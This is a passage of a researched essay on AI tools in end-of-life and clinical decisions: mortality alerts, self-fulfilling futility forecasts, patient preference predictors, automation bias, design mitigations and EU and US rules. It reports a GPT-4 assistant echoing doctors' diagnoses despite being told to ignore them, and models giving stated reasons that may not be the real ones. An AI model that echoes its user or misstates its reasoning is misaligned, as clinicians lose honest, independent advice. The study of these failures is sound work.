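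National quality measures count less treatment in the last two weeks of life as better care, but some patients want that treatment. In a later trial at the same university, 1,166 patients at high risk of dying answered a short questionnaire before their appointment. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. The Pennsylvania trials counted conversations and treatments, but did not measure whether treatment matched each patient's wishes.

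The algorithm raised many false alarms and missed many deaths. By the end of the 40-week trial, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, and patients below the 10% threshold accounted for 44% of all deaths. False alarms do little harm here, because they only lead to an early conversation, in which the patient can say that she wants every treatment available. False alarms would be much more dangerous if doctors stopped treatment because of them.

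Clinicians showed little sign of over-relying on the forecasts. Even with the prompts, they recorded no conversation at about 85% of high-risk visits. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, says in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of physicians produced most of the increase, while others doubted the flags. Clinicians may also have held some conversations without recording them and postponed others because they were busy.

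Parikh's group later made following the algorithm much easier, in a trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. A score based on treatment guidelines picked out patients with advanced cancer who might need palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. A referral went ahead unless the clinician objected within 48 hours and gave a reason. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians let 265 of 296 referrals (89.5%) stand. Of the patients at clinics with the system, 43.9% had a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% at clinics without it.

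The contrast with Pennsylvania fits the idea that people follow a system partly to save effort. Following the advice in Pennsylvania meant starting a difficult conversation, while in Tennessee it meant doing nothing. But the tasks were different, and many clinicians may have let a referral stand because they agreed with it. Patients were also a second check, since a nurse phoned to offer each of the 265 a visit and only 166 accepted.

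A smaller share of the Tennessee patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days (6.5% versus 16.1%), though this difference is based on 20 patients in total. Patients' quality of life did not improve significantly, nor did their sense that clinicians heard and understood them.

Alerts may also affect which clinician has the planning conversation more than whether the patient has one. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, sent hospital physicians alerts about patients at high risk of dying. These physicians recorded planning conversations with 34.7% of such patients, compared with 19.6% for physicians who got no alerts. For conversations recorded by any clinician, the gap was smaller (52.8% and 42.8%) and could have been due to chance. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, a trade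 report on a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a similar pattern across trials, in which automated alerts mainly increased consultations and planning notes and had weaker effects on hospice use, intensive care and families' distress.

A prompt that names a treatment option can have a more direct effect. *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients* describes a trial of prompts for intensive care clinicians to offer comfort-focused care as an alternative. With the prompts, orders for comfort care came after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and 10.9% of patients left hospital for hospice instead of 7.3%. The prompts had no clear effect on deaths in hospital.

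### Forecasts that make themselves come true

In intensive care, a forecast of death can cause the death it predicts. If doctors judge treatment futile and stop it, the patient usually dies, and the records count her death as another case in which treatment would have failed. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that AI could make this old problem worse by learning from such records.

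Imagine that software flags 100 patients on ventilators as certain to die. With full treatment, 80 of them would die and 20 would survive. If doctors stop treatment for all 100, everyone dies and the software appears to have been right every time. More generally, if doctors stop treatment for a share *w* of flagged patients, and a share *d* would die even with treatment, the recorded death rate is

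*w* + (1 − *w*) × *d*

The table compares this software with a much worse program, which flags patients of whom only 40 in 100 would die if treated:

| Flagged patients whose treatment stops | Recorded deaths per 100, better program | Recorded deaths per 100, worse program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| Half | 90 | 70 |
| 90% | 98 | 94 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

The more doctors rely on forecasts of death, the harder it becomes to tell a good program from a bad one. If they stop treatment because of a forecast and the patient dies, the forecast looks correct even if treatment would have saved the patient. If developers then retrain the program on these patients' records, it will learn that similar patients almost always die. It will forecast death more confidently, and doctors may stop treatment more often.

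Checking forecasts only against patients who stayed on treatment would help, but doctors probably continued treatment for those who looked strongest, so their survival would make the outlook for the rest seem too good. Records from hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment would be more informative, if their patients were similar.

In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors' choices also made an AI look right, but the doctors could have discovered the error by comparing treated patients in the two groups. That comparison is impossible when treatment stops for everyone the software flags, because no flagged patients are still being treated. The risk is much lower when a forecast only prompts a conversation or a palliative care visit. Parikh and colleagues found no difference in survival between their two groups over 24 weeks.

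Even an accurate forecast of death doesn't settle whether to continue treatment. Prince and colleagues note that any threshold for futility, such as a 1% chance of recovery, is arbitrary, and that a patient who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably want to take a very small chance. A doctor who stops treatment solely because a patient is 99% likely to die has also decided, on the patient's behalf, that the 1% chance isn't worth taking.

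### What other intensive care doctors would do

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch system that forecasts doctors' decisions rather than patients' deaths. The researchers built it from the choices of 36 intensive care physicians at two Amsterdam hospitals. Each physician read 25 invented cases and, for each one, chose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in 12 factors, including age, frailty, expected heart and lung damage, and whether the patient or family would find the likely disabilities acceptable.

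The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each factor a weight. A doctor enters the details of a real patient and sees what share of her peers would probably continue treatment and what share would probably withdraw it. In the published example, 9% would continue. Colours show which option each factor supports and how strongly.

According to the model's published weights, the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it are about 40 times lower for a patient aged 85 than for one aged 55, and about 27 times lower if the patient or family would most likely find the future disabilities unacceptable. These estimates are uncertain, and the model assumes that each 15-year step in age has the same effect, which the researchers' other analyses suggest is not quite true. Still, a 30-year difference in age appears to have influenced these physicians about as much as what the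 patient wanted. Someone who uses the system can see that both factors matter, but may not realise that following the majority means accepting how much weight these physicians gave to each.

Showing the weights is useful, since doctors may find it hard to say how much a patient's age affects their judgement. But the weights don't show that the judgement is right. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't show why physicians considered a factor relevant, and that it may reinforce majority opinion. They try to limit this effect by showing percentages instead of a recommendation, but a doctor who reads that 9% of her colleagues would continue may well treat that figure as a recommendation.

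Most physicians may also choose differently from most patients. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, and they recommend testing the model with the public and patient groups. The cases specified no disease and described a single moment, whereas real doctors reassess a patient over days. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology. The researchers built the system but did not test how seeing the percentages affects decisions.

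The system predicts choices, so a patient's survival or death cannot prove it wrong. But it could still reinforce itself. If doctors drift towards the majority choice it displays and the developers later repeat the survey, the new results will show more agreement, even though nobody has learned more about what is good for patients.

### How often families guess wrong

To test how well surrogates know what a patient would choose, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves, ask what treatment they would want, and have their surrogates predict the answers. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases.

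Prince and colleagues put surrogates' error rate in predicting a patient's wishes at between a third and a half. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Brian Earp and colleagues, describes surrogates' predictions as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which option is best, which is when the patient's own wishes matter most.

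Not all of this error is the surrogates' fault. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time, even among people with advance directives (written instructions about future treatment). A daughter may accurately remember what her mother wanted last year and still give the wrong answer today. Patients' answers to hypothetical questions are also an imperfect standard, because nobody knows how well they match what those patients would want if they were actually dying.

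### Predicting wishes from surveys and personal records

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as age, religion, education and experience of illness. A model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction: an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

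Earp and colleagues illustrate the problem with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey-based predictor might show that most young women with her background would refuse it, but S might be an exception.

Their alternative is a language model trained further on text by or about the patient. It could use her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with permission she gave while she was well. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. It might also estimate how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even though most women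 like her would not.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to a related prototype that Georg Starke and colleagues described in *NEJM AI*, which uses different machine-learning methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates.

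A predictor may reach an accuracy of about 70% with little information about the individual. In the ACPAgent workshops, a fixed rule that used no information about the participants would have matched 71% of their choices about CPR. A predictor's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison with the most common answer to each question. This doesn't show that Starke's prototype learned nothing about individuals, because the questions were different and the rule had the benefit of hindsight.

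If the prototype and a surrogate were right 70.6% and 68% of the time on the same yes-or-no questions, always following the prototype would get only 2 or 3 more decisions right per 100 than always following the surrogate. The prototype might be more useful as a second opinion. If their errors were independent, they would agree in about 57 cases out of 100 and both be right in 48 of those, so an answer they shared would be right 84% of the time (48/57). When they disagreed, the prototype would be right 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Independence is a generous assumption, because both may be wrong about a patient with unusual wishes. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate forms her view without seeing the prediction.

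Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which models predicted people's attitudes and values nearly as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that those models were given a transcript of an interview with each person, whereas a personal predictor would be trained on years of a person's messages and would probably be less accurate. The study also covered much more than medical treatment, so its good results don't show that a model can predict who would refuse a ventilator.

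Critics add that small changes in a question's wording, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that wording affects people too, and that developers can test many versions of a question and combine the answers. They think experiments should settle whether such a model does better than surrogates. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reported that no such system was yet in clinical use.

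### Relief for families, and who is responsible

The most humane argument for preference predictors is that they could help families. Surrogates often suffer stress, guilt and doubt about whether they made the right decision. A son deciding whether to stop his father's ventilator might find the decision easier with some evidence that his father would have agreed.

Many people like the idea of patient preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor used if an accident left them unable to decide. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour, but participants also worried that predictors could be used to limit expensive treatment or could introduce bias against minorities.

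Critics doubt that a prediction would reduce the burden on families, and some think it could add to it. If a son believes his father would want to live and the software predicts the opposite, he has to choose between his own knowledge of his father and what looks like his father's wish. Either choice gives him another reason to feel guilty. Some families may also resent a machine's part in the decision, as participants in Laakasuo's experiments did when an AI recommended withdrawing life support.

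Another risk is that nobody really makes the decision. The family may follow the prediction because it seems to come from the patient, while the doctor follows the family because the family has the legal authority to decide. Rid and Wendler's mildest option avoids this in principle, since the prediction is only something to discuss. Their weak default seems riskier given the Tennessee trial, in which clinicians let nine out of ten automatic referrals stand. A family in distress may find it even harder to object than a clinician replying to a routine message. But a referral only leads to an offer of a visit, so families might think much harder about a default that would end a life.

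### The patient's own reasons

Another objection would apply even to a very accurate predictor. Some philosophers argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for reasons she would have recognised as her own. S might refuse tube feeding because of her faith or a promise to her husband, but she is unlikely to refuse it because most women her age would. On this view, a survey-based predictor could give the right answer and still fail to respect her autonomy.

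Earp and colleagues designed the personal predictor partly to meet this objection. It would draw on S's own words and past decisions. They agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but see respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. If nobody knows what S wanted, a prediction from her own writing may respect her more than a relative's guess or a doctor's view of her best interests.

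Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when there is nothing better, but they rank any prediction below a wish the patient has deliberately expressed. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose. A person who writes one makes a decision, much as she does when she signs a will, and a program that correctly predicts her choice does not make that decision for her.

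This distinction seems right, and it limits what accuracy can achieve. If a patient's written instructions conflict with a prediction, the instructions should normally be followed, however accurate the predictor has been. But the distinction doesn't count against predictors when a patient left no instructions, because relatives are also guessing then. It also seems a reason to put more effort into helping people record their wishes while they can.

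Earp and colleagues report that two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested a predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to correct while she is well. Her approval would make the prediction her own decision. The draft could also influence her, as ACPAgent's recommendations seem to have influenced people who weren't sure what they wanted.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a personal predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's messages and records show what she wanted, the family and doctors can read them directly. If the messages and records don't show this, the model will still produce an answer, but it will have to rely on patterns from its general training. In Marchegiani's example, a model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. Its prediction would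 then rest on a population statistic, like Rid and Wendler's, but would appear in the patient's own voice.

Even when the messages contain relevant statements, training a model on them loses information. A woman might have written "just switch me off" as a joke after a bad day at work, or seriously after watching her mother die. Marchegiani points out that training removes the date, the recipient and the tone, which the family would need to judge how seriously to take the remark. Earp and colleagues suggested giving important material more weight in training, but Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which material is important can just read it.

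The dilemma leaves out cases in which many weak clues point the same way. Suppose a woman left ten remarks about independence, hospitals and old age, each 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a treatment as from someone who would accept it. If the clues are independent and the odds start even, the combined odds are 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 to 1 in favour of refusal. A relative reading the remarks one by one could easily miss how strong this combined evidence is, because each remark is weak on its own.

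So a predictor could in principle add something to the patient's remarks. In practice, the remarks would rarely be independent, since several might come from one bad week, and it would be hard to know whether the model had weighed them properly. Marchegiani also counts only expressed beliefs and commitments as properly individual evidence, so a collection of suggestive remarks would not meet that standard, however accurate the prediction. The argument is therefore stronger as an objection to presenting the output as the patient's own view than as proof that the output can't be accurate.

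Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

This would let a surrogate partly check the explanation. She could see that her mother wrote the remark about being switched off in 2011, and to whom. But she would not know what the search had missed, and in the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented details. A retriever that found three statements against a ventilator and missed one in favour could mislead a family even if everything it showed them was accurate.

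### Errors that fall unevenly

A predictor can be accurate on average and still serve some groups badly. If it were right for 77% of a majority group and 57% of a minority that made up a tenth of patients, its overall accuracy would be 75%. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the predictor did better than most surrogates, although it would do much worse for the minority.

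Ahmad writes that in the US, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. Cultural differences and a history of mistrust contribute to this gap, and hospitals may also record marginalised patients' wishes less fully. Software trained on past orders would learn the pattern without learning the reasons for it. Forcing it to predict refusal of CPR equally often in every group could introduce new errors by ignoring real differences in what people want.

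The two possible errors also differ in their consequences. If the software wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, she may die when she wanted a chance to live. If it wrongly predicts that she would accept CPR, her family and doctors may still be able to correct the mistake. Ahmad therefore suggests penalising the first error more heavily. If a wrong refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the software should predict refusal only when its probability exceeds

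*k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with *k* = 5, it is 83%. Someone has to choose *k*, and patients would choose different values. A woman who dreads a prolonged death on machines may consider unwanted CPR nearly as bad as dying too soon.

Surrogates have their own biases, so a predictor that is less accurate for a minority than for other patients could still serve that minority better than the present system. To find out, researchers would have to compare how accurately the software and families from the same group predict patients' wishes. They would also need recent evidence about each patient, because wishes change with illness. Ahmad warns that a system without date-stamped updates could preserve a "frozen self", a version of the patient that no longer exists.

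### Why surrogates might over-rely on a predictor

The strongest reason to expect over-reliance is that nobody would find out if a prediction was wrong. If doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether they did what she wanted. Earp and colleagues add that even a patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her. Researchers can test a predictor on people who are still able to decide, but this gives an average error rate and can't show whether the prediction for a particular patient was right.

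That part of the argument follows from the patient's condition and needs no experiment on surrogates. Claims about how surrogates would behave without feedback are inferences from other settings. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, doctors saw the outcome of every case and still concluded that a useless drug worked. A surrogate usually makes such a decision once or twice in her life and never learns whether she was right, so she has even less chance of discovering that a predictor is unreliable.

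An unconscious patient cannot object, whereas many patients in Tennessee declined a visit that their clinicians had not cancelled. Patients with dementia may still show what they like or fear, and Earp and colleagues think doctors and families should consider these signs. But a predictor meant to represent a patient's earlier self could lead people to give too little weight to the patient as she is now.

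Researchers have studied the wish for relief in surrogates, who report guilt and distress. In the small study that Refolo and colleagues describe, surrogates mostly favoured predictors. These results concern feelings and attitudes, and do not show that surrogates would follow a wrong prediction to escape blame. The closest evidence in the earlier studies comes from mock jurors, who blamed radiologists more for missing something an AI had flagged. A daughter may similarly expect her brothers to blame her more for overruling a prediction than for following it.

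A language model trained on a patient's messages can reproduce her vocabulary and phrasing even when it can't predict what treatment she would want. Earp and colleagues mention a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings whose answers to new questions were convincingly similar to his own. They offer this as evidence that personal predictors are feasible, but it also supports Marchegiani's worry, because a convincing style could make a guess sound like something the patient had said. A son may find it much harder to disagree with "I never wanted to be a burden, love", written in his father's manner, than with "probability of refusal: 60%".

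That is also an inference. Written explanations made lay people more likely to follow an AI's wrong skin diagnoses, but adding reasons to a recommendation on moral questions made little difference. Neither finding comes from relatives reading a message written in a dying person's style. They might find it moving and persuasive, or find it grotesque and reject it.

Knowing the patient also gives relatives a defence that lay people looking at photographs of moles did not have. A wife may remember a conversation in the car that was never mentioned in an email. That memory helps only if she trusts it over the software, and her own wishes may influence which predictions she trusts. Prince and colleagues cite research in which families often sought to prolong a relative's life because of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hope, even when the patient might not have wanted this. Such a family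 might accept a wrong prediction that the patient would want treatment and reject a correct one that she would not.

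## Designs and rules meant to reduce over-reliance

Willpower may not be enough for families and doctors to resist a persuasive AI recommendation, but designers can change when the recommendation appears and what information accompanies it. Regulators in Europe and the United States have also written rules that take automation bias into account.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A general warning that an AI can be wrong seems to offer little protection. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and Lyell's were told to double-check the prescribing program, but both groups still made many errors. Such a warning also doesn't indicate which recommendation to check.

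Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had been trained to use language models, for at least 10 hours according to the trial's registry entry.

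One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a confidence score for the case and a coloured light, both based on ratings from three other language models. According to the registry entry, red meant the score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant the models fully agreed.

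Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is an average over all six cases, and the trial's abstract doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice. If the signals made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong, roughly half the drop that planted errors seem to have caused in Qazi's first trial. But if the signals also made physicians doubt good advice, and lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, the gain on wrong advice was about 20 points.

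The difference matters because advice in a real clinic should be wrong much less than half the time. If the advice were wrong in 10% of cases, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points (0.1 × 15), while the second would lower it by 2.5 (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5).

The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. The other three models were unlikely to make the mistakes that the researchers had invented, but they may well make the same real mistakes as ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the light is green for 72 of the correct answers and 3 of the 10 errors. A doctor who checks only the 25 cases without a green light can catch up to 7 errors with a quarter of the work. But she has a reason not to look for the other three errors, because the light is green in those cases.

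Qazi and colleagues suggest that the signals could help preserve clinical judgement, but the higher scores don't show this. A physician could get the same benefit by simply obeying the lights, which would mean relying on three models to decide when to distrust a fourth. The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the lights together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### Deciding first

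Deciding first means that the user records a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. She has to look at the evidence before the recommendation can anchor her, and she then has her own answer to compare with the AI's.

In an influential early test in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The three designs did not eliminate over-reliance, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

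Many of the medical experiments already have people decide before they see advice, because researchers need a first answer to count how often people switch. Goddard's general practitioners answered before they saw any advice, and they still gave up about one in three right answers when the advice was wrong. In the ACPAgent workshops, people endorsed the opposite of a choice they had recorded minutes earlier. Deciding first may have made such reversals rarer, but only a comparison with people who saw the advice first can show this. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), for example, had no such comparison group in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. Their 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsidered after advice from GPT-4.

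Xu's dermatology experiment compared showing physicians the AI's output first with showing it later. Seeing it first seemed to make them defer to it more, though their final accuracy was about the same.

The main drawback of requiring doctors to do the whole task before seeing the AI's advice is the time it takes. The advice then saves them no effort, though saving effort is one reason hospitals buy these systems. A tired doctor can also get around the requirement by typing in a careless first answer.

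### A system that sets out where it disagrees

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, assigned 43 US physicians to answer before seeing the AI's answer and 27 to see the AI's answer first. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, analysed each case, then compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, marked where they agreed and differed, and gave the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The cases came from the first diagnostic trial by Goh's group.

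| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gap between deciding first and seeing the AI's answer first could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points against it. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better than those who decided first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

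This result is evidence against asking physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer as a way to raise accuracy with a good AI, but it is weak evidence about over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so a group that deferred more would tend to score higher. With a worse AI, the same deference could have made the AI-first group score lower than the other group.

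When physicians answered before consulting the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. A third of these physicians (14 of 43) never asked the AI a question or challenged it after pasting in the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed their answers in some way.

Having doctors decide first also had a drawback, because the AI tended to copy the doctor, as the models tested by Lopez and colleagues did. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. Nearly all physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. For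 those who had answered first, some of that confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

Designers could avoid this by having the doctor record her answer and hiding it from the model until the model has finished its own analysis. Both would then start from the evidence, and a disagreement would be more informative to her. No group in the trial was meant to work this way.

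Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, since Goh's physicians had gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. They may be right, but the two trials differed in other ways. Everett's physicians watched a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the system, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted the AI, so a second look at the case could explain part of their gain. Both AI groups could see the comparison of diagnoses, so the trial can't show how much it contributed.

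### Training and human sign-off

The evidence doesn't support relying on training alone. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors misled physicians even though they had received 20 hours of training. In the second trial, trained physicians did better when they got confidence signals, so training alone had left room for improvement. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may still have helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is still limited.

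Training doctors to recognise where a particular system fails could be more useful than training them to be suspicious in general, because general suspicion also leads them to reject good advice.

Hospitals often cite human sign-off, the rule that a clinician must approve what the AI recommends, as a safeguard. Sign-off gives the patient someone to question and hold responsible. But it gives the clinician no new information, so it catches only the errors she can already notice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were in effect signing off on the AI's grades, and even the very experienced ones were misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions. A clinician who expects a jury to blame her more for overruling a correct alarm has another reason to sign off.

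Requiring a second reviewer to sign off might help, depending on what that reviewer sees. If two reviewers each caught 45% of the AI's errors independently, together they would catch about 70% (1 − 0.55²). If the second reviewer saw the same recommendation and the first reviewer's approval, the same errors would probably mislead both, and together they could catch little more than 45%. An independent second reading costs almost as much as the first, so hospitals are tempted to skip it.

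### Decisions that depend on values

In a preference-sensitive decision, advice can be medically sound and still wrong for the patient, so catching wrong answers isn't enough. A system could ask the patient what she values before showing any advice, present the case for each option, or avoid recommending a single option. None of the studies described so far compared any of these designs, or labels that disclose a model's values, with an ordinary recommendation for a real treatment decision.

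Asking patients about their values first at least gives them something to compare the advice with. Trials of patient decision aids, which set out the options and often help people work out what matters to them, suggest that these aids can lead to choices that better fit people's values. But most of them contain no AI and don't recommend an option. A system can also collect a patient's values without using them well, as ACPAgent seems to have done.

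The best evidence for showing both sides comes from exam questions. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only an argument in favour, but they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones. The groups were small. An 84-year-old woman considering dialysis might benefit differently, by reading about the weekly hours in hospital that a one-sided argument could leave out. But the model would still control which points she reads and how vividly they are described.

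A system that gives no recommendation can still influence doctors, who may treat percentages like those in the Dutch intensive care tool as advice.

A better display might separate the facts from the values. In the growth-hormone example, with a 30% chance of success, the software could show the family that treatment is worthwhile if the extra height matters more than about 3.3 times as much to the boy as the injections and their risks. Researchers can check the 30%, and the boy and his parents can discuss how much the height matters to him. Few people weigh decisions as ratios, so a doctor would have to turn this into ordinary questions. Some patients also want to be told what to do, and a system that never recommends anything would leave them with a harder decision.

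Researchers could test all three designs by choosing at random which option the AI favours, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their analysts. If a design protects people's own values, their choices should depend less on which option the AI favours. When a patient can't be asked, the surrogate could write down what she thinks the patient would want before she sees a prediction, so that any agreement between her answer and the prediction counts as extra evidence.

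### The European rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human to act on. A related article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

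The high-risk category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 won't apply to these systems until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, delayed it by a year, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems that triage emergency patients or classify emergency calls are on a separate list of high-risk uses, and Article 14 will apply to them from 2 December 2027.

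The requirements may also be narrowed before they apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, explains that the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already contains equivalent requirements for AI. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the sectors where this overlap could occur.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and overrule it. Awareness is a weak safeguard, judging by the trained physicians in Qazi's study. The power to overrule the system is necessary, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study had it and still over-relied on the AI. Tools for interpreting the output could include heat maps, which failed to protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour's study. Article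 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a company could meet much of it with good instructions and an override button.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from a face or another physical feature. At least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for systems that analyze medical scans or predict a patient's death.

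### The American rule

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for health professionals falls outside that regulation. The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support professionals' judgement without directing it. Fourth, professionals must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

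The FDA can regulate software that fails a condition as a device, but failing doesn't mean the software is banned. Programs that read X-rays always fail the first condition, so the fourth matters mostly for text, risk scores and lists of options.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it uses. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including which patients the data came from. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing information. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because it doesn't show the doctor which variables most influenced its suggestions. In another, software that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because the doctor can't open the full studies behind the ranking.

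The information about testing is probably the most useful part, because it can show doctors which of their patients the system may work poorly for.

The evidence is weaker for showing clinicians which factors influenced a recommendation. The intensive care clinicians in Sivaraman's study found the sepsis system more useful when they saw a chart of these factors, but the chart did not change how often they chose the recommended treatment. Afolabi and colleagues found that the reasons a language model gives may not be the real ones, so a doctor who reviews them could be checking reasons that did not produce the recommendation.

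Access to sources can also backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources cited with the model's answers supported them. When the model disagreed with their own answer, they responded as follows:

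| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No source judged supportive | 34% | 8% |
| At least one source judged supportive | 77% | 65% |

Physicians accepted much more advice, both right and wrong, when they thought a source supported it, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrank from 26 points to 12. The sources may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that the source supported it. Still, physicians accepted wrong advice even when they had a source to review.

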